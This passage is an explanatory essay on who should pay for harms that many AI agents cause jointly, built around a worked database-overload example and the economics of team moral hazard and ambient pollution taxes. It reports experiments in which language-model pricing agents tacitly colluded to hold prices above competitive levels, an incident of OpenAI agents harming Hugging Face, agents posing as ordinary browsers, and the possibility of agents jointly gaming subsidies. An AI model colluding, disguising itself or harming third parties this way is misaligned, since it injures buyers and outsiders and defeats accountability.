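# Assigning responsibility for harms that emerge only from many AI agents acting together

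## What is a harm that no single AI agent can be blamed for?

A joint harm is damage that several agents cause together and that nobody can identify just by looking at what each one did. Long before computers, dozens of farms could pollute one river and thousands of drivers could jam one road, though no farmer or driver did much alone. Software that acts for people and companies can now cause such harms faster, and between parties who have never heard of each other. Somebody then has to decide who should pay for the damage, and whether making them pay would have prevented it.

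*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent has no money of its own, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter a program. Any charge therefore has to fall on the operator, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts.

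How hard it is to assign responsibility depends a good deal on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where agents meet unknown counterparties and nobody is in charge. A single owner owes the same amount however the harm is divided among its agents. In the summer of 2026 about 1,200 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, harmed another AI developer, Hugging Face, as CBS News reported in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026). Because OpenAI owned all the agents, it was easy to identify who should pay. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces,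 $100M Compute*.

Spread a harm of that kind over a thousand separate operators and the bill has no obvious address.

### Four operators and one database

In a hypothetical case, four operators run agents that query the same public database, much as AI crawlers already put load on real websites. The database's owner can measure the total load, X thousand requests an hour, but cannot tell how much came from each operator.

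An operator whose agents send x thousand requests an hour gains 10x − x²/2, in some unit of money. The first requests fetch the most useful data and later ones fetch less useful data, so at a rate of x, another thousand requests an hour are worth about 10 − x. A total load of X thousand requests an hour also does X²/8 of damage to the database's owner and its other users, through slow answers, failed queries and extra server costs.

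If nobody charges for the requests, each operator keeps sending them until another request is worth nothing to it, which happens at x = 10. Each of the four operators then gains 50, for a total of 200. But their combined load is 40, which causes 40²/8 = 200 in damage and cancels the entire gain.

Economists call such damage an externality, meaning harm that falls on others rather than on whoever causes it. Good intentions do little to prevent it. Suppose one operator cuts its requests from 10 to 5 while the others carry on. Its own gain falls from 50 to 37.5. The damage falls by about 47, but only others benefit from that reduction. Ten requests each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no operator can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

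If all four operators send the same amount x, their total gain minus the damage is 40x − 4x², which peaks at x = 5. The load is then 20 and the damage is 50. The operators gain 37.5 each, or 150 in all, so the net gain is 100 instead of 0.

The standard way to reach the best load goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for taxing activities that harm others. In its modern form, the tax equals the marginal harm, which is the extra harm caused by one more unit of the activity, given what everyone else does. In the database example, the marginal harm of another thousand requests is X/4, so it is 10 at a load of 40 and 5 at the best load of 20. If operators must pay 5 per thousand requests, each one continues only as long as another thousand is worth more than 5 to it, so it stops at x = 5 without being ordered to.

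This works in theory, and often in practice where a meter exists. But the bill is a price multiplied by a quantity, and the database's owner doesn't know the quantity.

### Pricing agents that never agree on a price

Experiments with pricing agents suggest that better logs would not fully solve the problem of assigning blame, because the problem remains even when every relevant action is on record.

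The concern predates language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The programs learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. They punished price cuts for a time, then gradually returned to high prices.

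Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with language models. Two firms sold competing products over 300 periods, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. The researchers instructed each agent, in plain language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperating with the rival, retaliating against it, or the fact that it was a program. Each agent received the history of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. The agents had no other way to communicate.

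The researchers compared the agents' prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single period, the pair of prices at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists treat this as the competitive level. The agents' prices ended up above it under both versions of the instructions tested. When the instructions only repeated that profit mattered, the two firms' joint profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn. When the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. According to the paper's 2026 version, the finding also holds with GPT-5.2.

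Fish and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. The agents wrote down plans for their next move, and some of these plans warned against starting a price war. When the researchers reset a run and replaced the agent's plan with such a warning, its price rose substantially. On average, the agents also responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several periods. Human cartels hold together through the same kind of retaliation, but these agents had not agreed to anything.

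The blame for an overcharge is hard to divide. A firm that charges a high price while its rival stays cheap mostly loses customers, and buyers are mainly harmed when the rival is expensive too. Even the full price history does not show how much of the overcharge the first firm's agent caused. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites field evidence from Assad and colleagues (2024) that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. If the firms in such a market are considered in the order they adopted, the last one seems to add the whole harm and the earlier ones none, even though they all did the same thing.

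The effect is less robust than the early experiments suggested. Keppo and colleagues ran pricing agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how similar they were. Two agents that both aimed at long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of the two aimed at short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. With more long-run agents, it rose to 36% for three, then fell to 11% for four and 3% for five. Fish and colleagues found that their result held when the firms used different pricing algorithms, so the two papers do not fully agree, but they varied different things.

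In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) trace much of the variation to how the operator sets up the agent. They studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language model agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they posted a price every period and worked from raw histories that included the rival's prices. When agents worked from summaries of past results and only periodically chose a probability distribution over prices, they moved towards the competitive price against copies of themselves. In some mixed pairs, both sellers' prices stayed above cost.

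High prices are not inevitable, and operators' choices affect them, which is a reason to blame the operators. But each operator chooses alone, and the consequences depend on what its rival chose, which makes it harder to blame either one.

### Four reasons why nobody can identify a contribution

The harm can't be attributed to a single agent in either the database case or the pricing case, but the reasons differ, and a remedy for one may be useless for the other. "Nobody can tell who did it" can mean any of four things, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

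Sometimes nobody measured each party's contribution. In the database owner's case, each operator sent a definite number of requests, but nobody recorded it, just as nobody records how much fertiliser washes off a particular field. This rules out both Pigou's charge on each operator's own requests and any formula for calculating shares, since both depend on knowing what each party did. A charge based on the total load is still possible, because the owner knows X. The obvious remedy is to install a meter that records each operator's requests.

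Metering each operator's requests does not determine its share of the damage when the contributions interact. Suppose the owner has perfect logs and they show all four operators sending 10. One operator alone would have done damage of 10²/8, or 12.5. The same operator arriving after the other three raises the damage from 112.5 to 200, so it adds 87.5. Both figures are correct. If the owner billed every operator for what it would have done alone, the bills would total 50, and if the owner billed each as the last to arrive, they would total 350, but the actual damage is 200. No operator has its "own part" of the damage until somebody picks a rule for dividing the total. Reid and colleagues make the same point about failures in systems of agents generally, which "do not decompose across individual agents". Pigou's charge still works, because it requires only the effect of one more request, which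 is well defined.

Overdetermination is another case, in which more agents acted than the harm required. If the database in the example crashed once the load passed 25, instead of slowing down gradually, four operators sending 10 each would bring the load to 40 and crash it. Without any one of them, the load would still be 30 and the database would still crash. No operator's action is therefore a but-for cause, the legal term for an action without which the harm would not have happened. A court that insists on but-for causation would hold none of the four liable. If each operator were charged for the harm that would have been avoided without it, each charge would be zero. The marginal harm at that load is also zero, because one more request does nothing further to a database that has already crashed. A charge on the total harm, or an agreed rule for splitting it, would at least make the operators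 pay. It is less clear whether this would change anyone's behaviour, because no operator could have avoided the crash by holding back alone.

In the remaining case, the actions are clear but the identities or records are missing. For example, the logs show 10 thousand requests from some address, and nobody knows whose agents sent them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that this is common. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only 7 published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and 6 presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. Missing identities rule out more remedies than any of the other problems do, because every scheme that charges operators requires knowing who they are. Even a charge on the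 total load requires at least a list of operators. The remaining option is to prevent harm at the point of contact, such as by limiting how many requests the database will accept.

Records can be missing even when everyone involved has been identified. An agent's conduct may depend on messages it exchanged with other companies' agents, and no single log then contains the full record. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability in AI systems, describes an extreme case. On platforms built for agents to interact, a harmful strategy may develop through exchanges with thousands of other agents, and the harm "may be untraceable to any single human principal's choices". These gaps rule out calculating each agent's share of responsibility, which requires reconstructing what would have happened without that agent.

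Work on the identity problem is well under way. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors already register every agent and tie it cryptographically to a verified person or organisation. This would help identify whom to charge, but it would not solve the problems of interaction or overdetermination. In the pricing experiments, everyone knows which firm each agent works for, but that doesn't make it any easier to divide the overcharge among the firms.

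### Who answers for an agent, and for how much

Before the law can divide responsibility among several agents, it must also settle who, if anyone, answers for the harm that a single agent does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, separate this problem from that of allocating responsibility among several agents once it is clear who answers for each one.

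The single-agent problem arises because liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable. Hammond and colleagues add that there is little case law on what developers and users should expect of an agent.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider who could be liable under United States law. If a court treats the agent as a product, its provider may be strictly liable, which means liable however careful it was. If a court treats the agent's work as a service, the party that delegated the task may be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or supervising it badly, or it may answer for the agent much as an employer answers for an employee. Software has features of both a product and a service,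 so either treatment is possible. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that a California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. That law does not settle whether the provider or the user should pay, and saying that the "operator" pays assumes that this has been settled.

Hammond and colleagues are more hopeful that responsibility can be divided among several agents, provided the single-agent problem can be solved. They point to existing doctrines such as joint and several liability, under which a victim may recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Others see more of a gap. Companies whose agents deal with each other can divide the risk by contract, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that collective behaviour can injure people outside the contract, who can rely only on the general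 law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law treats new technology, has left open how such contracts would interact with the general law when several AI agents are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says that in practice, once agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads over owners, users and designers "in ways that resist clean attribution".

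Hammond and colleagues return to this problem in their chapter on ethics, where they call it accountability diffusion. They compare it to the bystander effect, in which each member of a crowd leaves it to the others to act, and they expect it to be worse when the outcome is emergent and nobody can attribute it to a particular agent. They call for mechanisms that share credit, blame and responsibility among AI systems acting together and give those systems a reason to cooperate in reducing the harm.

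The last requirement is the hardest to meet. It is easy to divide the database's bill of 200 into four shares, but much harder to divide it so that each operator, looking only at its own share, sends 5 thousand requests an hour instead of 10 thousand.

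## Why does dividing the bill among the operators fail to deter?

The simplest way to bill the four operators is to charge each a quarter of the damage, so that the payments cover it exactly. The marginal harm is X/4, so an operator that sends another thousand requests an hour pays a quarter of that, or X/16. It therefore stops where 10 − x = X/16. If all four do the same, X is 4x, and x is 8.

Eight is less than the 10 that each operator would send for free, but well above the ideal of 5. The total load is 32, which causes 128 in damage. Each of the four operators gains 48 from its requests and pays 32 for its share of the damage, so their combined net gain is 64 out of a possible 100.

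Changing the percentages does not help. If the owner billed one operator for everything, that operator would cut its requests to 2, the other three would go back to 10 each, and the load would again be 32. Any fixed percentages that add up to 100 lead to the same load, because whatever the owner takes off one operator's bill goes onto another's. Unequal shares make the cuts more uneven, and the net gain drops to 40 when one operator pays for everything.

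### Holmström's theorem

Replacing fixed percentages with a more sophisticated formula would not solve the problem, as the economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He studied workers whose individual effort nobody can observe. Each worker bears the whole burden of working harder but receives only part of what the extra work produces, so each does too little. Operators who share a bill have the opposite problem, since each keeps the whole benefit of its extra requests but pays for only part of the damage.

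The theorem covers payment rules that depend only on the joint outcome and satisfy budget balance, meaning the payments add up to exactly the harm. No such rule makes the best behaviour a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short for smooth rules. Let H(X) be the damage at load X, and let tᵢ(X) be operator i's payment. H′ and tᵢ′ are the amounts by which these rise when the load grows by one unit.

- At the best load, one more unit of requests is worth exactly the marginal harm, H′, to each operator.
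- An operator looking after itself stops when one more unit is worth only what it adds to that operator's own payment, tᵢ′.
- All n operators will therefore stop at the best load only if tᵢ′ = H′ for every one of them, which means that their payments together rise by n × H′.
- Under budget balance the payments together always equal H(X), so together they rise by H′.

These last two requirements conflict unless there is only one operator or the marginal harm is zero. In the database example, each of the four operators has to face the full marginal harm of 5, which makes 20 in all, but the bill to be divided grows by only 5.

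Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it leaves out rules under which payments jump at some threshold. Border's full proof covers those rules too. Suppose that the total load is 20 and one operator raises its own load from 5 to 6, gaining 4.5 before any change in its payment. Nobody can tell which operator it was, so a rule that deters all four has to raise every operator's payment by at least 4.5, or at least 18 in total. But the damage has risen only from 50 to about 55, and under budget balance the total payments can rise only by the same 5. Whatever payments the rule sets for a load of 21, at least one operator will gain by sending the extra requests.

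The shortfall grows with the number of operators. The table uses the same database and the same equal split, and varies only the number of operators.

| Operators | Best requests each | Requests each under an equal split | Best possible net gain | Net gain under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 8 | 67 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 64 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 120 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 8 | 143 | −320 |

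Two operators come close to the best result. With six, the damage cancels the gain, and with ten, the group would be better off without the database. Each operator sends 8 in every row because a larger group raises the marginal harm by the same factor that it reduces each operator's share. Buying more servers would not solve the problem either. If the owner enlarged the database in proportion to the number of operators, so that 5 each remained ideal, ten operators would send 9.1 each and a hundred would send 9.9, almost as much as if nobody charged them.

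Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) similarly conclude in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that when an employer sees only joint output, small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones. They found that American survey data on workers were consistent with this.

The theorem does not apply to shares that the owner calculates from each operator's own requests, such as the Shapley value, because those payments depend on more than the total. It also assumes that harm rises smoothly. In the version of the example where the database crashes once the load passes 25, suppose a crash costs 100. If each operator sends 6.25, the load is exactly 25. An operator that went up to 10 would gain about 7 but pay 25, its quarter of the crash cost, so an equal split deters it. However, sending 10 each is also a Nash equilibrium, because the database would still crash if any one operator cut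 back, and each would pay 25 regardless. In such a case, splitting the bill can deter operators from starting to overload the database, but it gives them no reason to stop if they are all already doing so.

### Exceptions that keep the budget balanced

Holmström's proof also assumes that operators care only about their average payment. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, dropped this assumption. Risk-averse people would rather pay 100 for certain than face a one-in-four chance of paying 400. A group of such people can deter its members with a lottery in which net payments never exceed the harm. In what Rasmusen calls the "scapegoat" contract, if the outcome is worse than it should be, one randomly chosen member pays a very large sum and the others receive whatever exceeds the damage. In the "massacre" contract, everyone except one randomly chosen member pays, and that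 member receives the excess. Rasmusen proved that, for identical members, the massacre contract works whenever any other budget-balanced contract does, because it exposes a member who cheats to the greatest possible risk.

The lottery works only if members are risk-averse enough or can pay large enough penalties. *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms* makes the same point about pollution, in reply to the economist Anastasios Xepapadeas's proposal to fine firms at random. Random fines cannot make risk-neutral firms comply, because such firms consider a random fine no worse than an ordinary share with the same average. This is a serious limitation for AI operators, since a large company can absorb most fines and has little reason to fear a gamble, while a small one may fear it but go bankrupt before paying. Rasmusen's model also leaves out bad luck, which Rasmusen considers a major weakness.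 If a burst of innocent traffic could overload the database, the massacre would sometimes punish three operators that had done nothing wrong.

The punishment described in Rasmusen's paper can still deter where logs exist but are unreliable. The group can use poor evidence about individual behaviour to choose whom to punish. It will often choose the wrong member, but the threat still deters because the bad total triggers the punishment.

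A second group of exceptions relies on working out who is innocent. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, showed that a balanced budget allows full efficiency if, whenever one member misbehaves, the total shows that at least one of the others is innocent. The group can then fine everyone who might be responsible and give the excess to the innocent member. Suppose that operator A could add requests only in blocks of three thousand and the other three only in blocks of two thousand. Starting from a load of 20, a rise to 23 would have to come from A. A rise to 22 could not have come from A, so the owner could fine the other three without knowing which of them was responsible.

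Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, found that many partnerships meet the condition, including almost all those in which each member has a finite list of possible actions. This result is probably less useful than it sounds, because it depends on measuring the total so exactly that small differences identify people, and ordinary web traffic fluctuates far too much for that.

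When total output doesn't show that any member is innocent, the members can sometimes vary their effort so that it does. Legros gives an example with two partners whose output is the sum of their efforts, where the best effort is 1 each. The first partner usually works at 1 but occasionally does nothing, and the second usually works at 1 but occasionally works at 2. If both keep to this, output is never below 1 or above 3. Output below 1 therefore proves that the second partner slacked, and output above 3 proves that the first did more than agreed. The guilty partner pays the other, so the budget balances. The penalty has to be large because the second partner's slacking can be detected this way only when the first happens to be idle.

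Legros and Matthews showed that in a large class of partnerships, the group can get as close to full efficiency as its members' ability to pay allows if one partner takes an inefficient action with small probability. For the database, this would mean having an operator occasionally send the wrong number of requests on purpose, backed by the threat of enormous fines, which a regulator seems unlikely to order.

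Real outcomes also depend on chance. In *Efficiency in partnerships*, Legros and Matsushima (1991) worked out exactly when a balanced budget can still achieve efficiency in that case. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet explain in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty* that the test compares what members would gain by misbehaving with how much the pattern of outcomes would differ depending on who misbehaved. If one member's misconduct tends to cause slow answers and another's tends to cause failed queries, the pattern carries some information about who was responsible. Legros and Matsushima also found that when liability is limited, only the members' average ability to pay matters, not how it is spread among them, unless the scheme has to meet further conditions.

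The four operators fail this test because a thousand extra requests have the same effect whoever sends them. Harms that either happen or don't are also difficult. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet discuss an example by Radner and colleagues (1986) in which two partners can observe only whether output is high or low, and either level can occur whatever they do. Even if the partners are very patient and work together indefinitely, they fall short of the best result by at least a fixed amount. An outage that nobody can trace gives about as little information about what each operator did.

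### Bringing in someone from outside

The innocent party can be someone other than an operator. Legros points out that a manager whose actions do not affect output is always known to be innocent of a shortfall, so the manager can receive the fines. This was Holmström's own solution. When things go wrong, the operators together pay more than the harm, or a team of workers receives less than it produced, and an outsider keeps the difference.

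In the database example, the owner could charge each operator 12.5 when the total load is 20 or less, so that the four charges cover the damage of 50. If the load goes above 20, each operator pays 30. When the other three send 5, an operator can gain at most 12.5 by sending more, but its charge would rise by 17.5. All four sending 5 is therefore now a Nash equilibrium. The owner has to know the best load but still needs no information about individual operators.

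Handing money to an outsider is awkward for a group of partners. Legros doubts that they would agree to give up what they own, and notes that real partnerships generally share all their profit. A regulator avoids this problem because it can impose the charge. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, sees "no a priori reason why budget balancing must hold" in environmental regulation. Fines can go to the treasury, and nobody expects them to equal the damage exactly. A platform that controls access to a service could write the same terms into its contracts, if operators valued the access enough to accept them.

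However, the outsider now profits from the harm. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this gives the outsider a moral hazard of its own, and they offer it as a reason why such schemes are less common than plain supervision. In the database case, if one operator goes up to 10, the load is 25, the damage is 78 and the fines total 120. An owner that keeps the fines is 42 better off. The operator loses only 5 by breaking the rule, so the owner could pay it 6 to do so and still gain 36. The owner could also send the extra requests itself or misreport the load.

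The outsider should keep some financial interest in the penalty, at least where the scheme is voluntary. Rasmusen observes that after a bad outcome, all the members would like to cancel the contract and avoid the penalty, and an outsider who is owed the money has a reason to enforce it. But this also gives the outsider a reason to want the bad outcome. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that the payments can be made to balance on average when everyone behaves well, so the outsider need not profit in the long run, though it can still profit from causing a particular incident.

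A public regulator is probably safer in this role than a platform, as long as its budget does not depend on the fines. Legros mentions that the money could go to a charity, which would play no part in measuring the load. A platform that sets the threshold, measures the load and keeps the fines is the worst choice.

A sudden jump in the charge has other drawbacks. If all four operators already send 10, none of them saves money by cutting back alone, so they may all keep sending 10. A random burst of traffic could also push a compliant group over the threshold and more than double everyone's bill. The outside party can avoid the jump by charging every operator the full amount of any increase in damage, an approach Segerson developed for water pollution.

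## What happens if every operator is charged for the total harm?

Regulators of rivers and lakes have long had the same problem as the database's owner. When rain washes fertiliser off several farms into a river, a monitoring station downstream measures how much arrives but not how much came from each farm. Economists call this nonpoint source pollution. *The Economics of Non-Point-Source Pollution* (Xepapadeas, 2011) defines it as pollution whose sources and individual amounts nobody can observe accurately enough, although a regulator can typically observe the total concentration.

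Segerson's scheme, written up in 1985 and published in 1988, charges every suspected polluter according to the total pollution, without using the amount each one emitted. Economists call such a charge an ambient tax. It has two parts, which a regulator can use separately or together. The first is a rate, t, multiplied by the measured pollution minus a target, so each polluter pays when the total is above the target and receives a subsidy when it is below. The second is a fixed penalty, k, which each polluter pays whenever the total exceeds the target, however small the excess.

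An ambient tax depends on the pollution itself and leaves each polluter to find its own cheapest way of reducing it. A tax on something visible, such as how much soil each farm loses, might seem simpler, but the fields that lose the most soil are not always the ones that pollute the river. A flat fee for every registered AI agent would have the same fault, since an operator would owe as much for an agent that sent ten requests as for one that sent ten thousand.

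### Setting the rate and the penalty

Rainfall changes how much fertiliser reaches the river, so a farmer who cuts back makes a good result more likely but can't guarantee it. Suppose the database's measured load also varies at random around the operators' total because of visits from ordinary users, with a standard deviation of 4,000 requests an hour.

An operator is deciding whether to cut its requests a little further. Let c be the gain it would give up, d the fall in the expected load, and p the rise in the probability that the load stays within the target. The cut saves the operator t × d through the rate and k × p through the penalty. An operator that cares only about its average payment keeps cutting until the saving no longer exceeds the cost, which happens where

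c = t × d + k × p.

The regulator works out c, d and p at the best level of pollution and then chooses t and k to make the equation hold there:

- With a rate and no penalty, t = c/d.
- With a penalty and no rate, k = c/p.
- With both, the regulator can choose any t and set k = (c − t × d)/p.

In the database example, each operator should send 5 thousand requests an hour. Sending a thousand fewer would cost an operator 5, so a rate used alone must be 5 per thousand requests of total load. The same cut raises the chance of staying within the target of 20 thousand by about 10 percentage points, so a penalty used alone must be about 50. Because traffic is random, each operator would pay that penalty half the time even if all four sent the right amount.

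Combining the rate with a penalty can limit the subsidies. At a rate of 5, each of the four operators receives 5 when the load is one thousand below the target. The subsidies total 20, but the reduction is worth only about 5 to the database's owner and users. Segerson describes this as each polluter getting credit for the entire reduction. At a rate of 1.25, the subsidies total about what the reduction is worth, and a penalty of 37.5 replaces the incentive lost by lowering the rate. Segerson also suggests varying the rates to reward polluters who do more than their share, though a regulator that could identify them would have less need for the scheme.

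Free-riding disappears because each operator pays for all the harm it adds rather than a share of it. When one operator sends another thousand requests, its bill rises by 5, the full marginal harm. The other three operators' bills also rise by 5, but this does not reduce the first operator's bill. Holmström's theorem does not rule out this arrangement, because the payments do not have to add up to the total harm.

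Once the scheme is running, the regulator only needs to measure the total. According to Segerson, setting it up also requires estimates of what it costs polluters to cut back, how much damage the pollution does, and how each polluter's cuts affect the total.

### Charging the four operators

Different versions of the charge are easy to compare without the random traffic. The most literal version bills each operator for the full damage, X²/8. Another thousand requests then cost the sender X/4, which equals the marginal harm. Each operator stops adding requests when 10 − x = X/4, and if all four do this, x is 5.

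This full-damage charge is useful when the owner knows little about the operators. It depends only on the damage, so the owner does not have to work out the best load or what the requests are worth to anyone. But it collects 200 for a harm of 50. Each operator pays 50 for requests that bring it a gain of 37.5, so it would rather leave. If one leaves, the other three each send 5.7, gain 41 and pay 37, so they stay. Losing that one operator reduces the net gain, after subtracting the damage, from 100 to 86.

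The owner can solve this by refunding 37.5 to each operator whatever the load. Each operator then pays a net 12.5, and the four payments add up to the damage of 50. This does not contradict Holmström, because the budget balances only at a load of 20. At a load of 21, the operators would together pay about 15 more than the damage.

The owner could instead charge each operator 5 for every thousand requests by which the total exceeds 20, and pay it 5 for every thousand by which the total falls short. Each operator sends requests until another thousand is worth only 5 to it, so x is again 5. The load is then 20 and nobody pays anything, so the owner and the other users bear the damage of 50 themselves. Segerson (2022) explains in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* that when individual contributions add up, a constant rate makes the right amount a dominant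 strategy, meaning it is an operator's best choice whatever the others do. Under the full-damage charge, by contrast, an operator must predict the load to know what another request will cost.

A fixed penalty for any load above 20 works like the jump in charges that an outsider might impose. With any penalty over 12.5, sending 5 each is an equilibrium, but so is sending 10 each. A larger penalty does not remove this bad equilibrium and adds others. If the penalty is over 50, two operators can send 10 each while the other two send nothing, because an idle operator that sent anything would trigger a penalty larger than its gain. This meets the target, but the operators' combined gain is 100 instead of the 150 they would get by sending 5 each. Segerson notes that a group can meet a threshold in infinitely many ways, most of which divide the work inefficiently.

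### Operators that cooperate with each other

All these results assume that each operator acts separately in its own interest. If the four operators instead agree on a common plan, every thousand requests they cut brings each of them 5, or 20 in all, while a thousand requests are never worth more than 10 to any operator. The four therefore send no requests and receive 5 × 20 = 100 each, compared with the 37.5 each would have earned by using the database. The owner pays them 400 in total.

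Two of the four operators can gain by stopping their requests even if the other two continue. The load falls to 10, and each operator that stopped receives 50, which is more than the 37.5 it gave up.

Operators can also gain by colluding against the full-damage charge, even though it pays no subsidy. If they all cut back to 2 each, each bill falls from 50 to 8. Segerson concludes that collusion is a danger when a scheme pays subsidies or when operators have to pay something even if everyone behaves well. The remedy is to charge for load above the best level and pay nothing for load below it. With a charge of 5 per thousand on total load above 20, the operators send 5 each whether or not they collude. They also have no reason to stay at 10 each, because an operator that cuts back immediately saves 5 per thousand.

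| Charge on each operator | Requests each, acting alone | Payment by each | Requests each, if all collude | Net gain if all collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damage | 5 | 50 | 2 | 64 |
| 5 per thousand above 20, with a subsidy below | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 per thousand above 20, no subsidy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Fixed penalty of 13 above 20 | 5 or 10 | 0 or 13 | 5 | 100 |

The charge without a subsidy looks best here, though it is less attractive once the random traffic returns. Cutting requests then lowers an operator's bill only when the load is above 20, about half the time, so the rate has to double to 10. Each operator pays 16 on average even when everyone behaves, and colluding operators would cut back to about 4 each to reduce their bills. That lowers the net gain by only about 4%, a much smaller loss than an empty database would cause.

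Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, adjust the rate according to whether the group cooperates. A fully cooperating group counts the charge on every member, so a quarter of the usual rate is enough for four operators, or 1.25 instead of 5 for the database. But a regulator usually cannot see whether a group cooperates. If the regulator charges 1.25 and the operators are acting separately, each sends 8.75.

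Letting groups choose between a high and a low rate on the total does not solve this. Cooperating groups need the lower rate, but Millock and Salanié prove that any set of options that sorts the groups gives them the higher one, because they cope better with it. Their solution is to let each group choose between an individual charge of 5 on metered requests and a charge of 1.25 on the total load. Operators that act separately keep 12.5 each with the meter but 5.5 without it, so they choose the meter. A cooperating group keeps 12.5 either way, so a small discount would persuade it to do without. If metering is possible, the owner then pays for it only where it is needed.

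Cooperation is a bigger problem with AI agents than with farmers. Some agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without any agreement. Agents that choose how many requests to send might similarly learn to collect a subsidy together, without their operators planning it. A regulator would be wise to avoid subsidies for that reason alone.

### What each operator has to know

An operator's response to an ambient tax depends on what it believes about its own effect on the total. Cabe and Herriges concluded in *The Regulation of Heterogenous Non-Point Sources of Pollution Under Imperfect Information* (1990) that the regulator would have to find out what polluters believe about how their emissions reach the water, and perhaps change those beliefs. They returned to the problem in *The regulation of non-point-source pollution under imperfect and asymmetric information* (1992). In the database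 example, suppose one operator wrongly believes the servers answer half its requests from a stored copy, without loading the database. It will think each thousand requests costs it 2.5 instead of 5, and will send 7.5 thousand.

In *Economics of Water Quality Protection*, the USDA Economic Research Service argues that charging every producer for the total harm is close to unworkable, because each producer would need to know about the production and runoff of all the others, and the regulator would need to understand each producer's beliefs. This seems too pessimistic when the charge is a constant rate on a total that is the sum of the operators' contributions, since each operator then needs to know only its own contribution. The database's owner could publish how it counts requests and settle most disagreements.

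The objection is much stronger when contributions interact. The effect of one seller's price on the total overcharge depends on what its rival charges, so under a constant rate the seller's best choice now depends on the rival too. The total is also harder to observe. A monitoring station can measure a pollutant directly, but an overcharge is the actual price minus a competitive price that a regulator can only estimate.

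Operators may also believe, correctly, that they are too small to noticeably affect the total. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, points out that a polluter who takes the total as given will treat the tax as a fixed cost and keep polluting as before. Karp cites car drivers as an example and expects ambient taxes to work only in small groups, such as the farmers in one watershed.

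Strictly speaking, adding more operators does not weaken the incentive. At a rate of 5, a thousand extra requests cost the sender 5 whether it has three neighbours or three million. But in a crowd, an operator has more trouble distinguishing its own contribution from the random changes in its bill. Software that calculates the expected cost of each request might respond where a driver would not, but only if its operator tells it about the charge. Millock and Salanié treat polluters who do not see their own effect as a case for metering and an ordinary individual tax.

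Operators decide when to send requests as well as how many to send. Suppose the load is 10 half the time and 30 the other half, instead of a steady 20. The average load is the same, but because damage rises faster than the load, the average damage is 62.5 instead of 50. A constant rate with a subsidy costs the operators the same on average in both cases, so it gives them no reason to spread out their requests.

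*Ambient taxes when polluters have multiple choices* (Horan, Shortle and Abler, 1998) examines how to design ambient taxes for such cases. One solution, as Segerson's review explains, is to let the rate follow the marginal harm from moment to moment. Another is to base the charge on the total damage. Either would make bursts of traffic expensive, and AI agents can easily shift their requests to quieter hours. This is a good reason to prefer the full-damage charge with a refund, despite its weakness against collusion.

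Damage-based charges become more complicated when polluters and the regulator have different information about the environment and about random events. According to *Ambient Taxes Under m-Dimensional Choice Sets, Heterogeneous Expectations, and Risk-Aversion* (Horan, Shortle and Abler, 2002), the best taxes then differ from firm to firm, and further incentives are needed to influence which methods each firm uses to cut pollution. The regulator would need to know more to set such taxes, and the scheme would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

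### Large bills, risk and the freedom to leave

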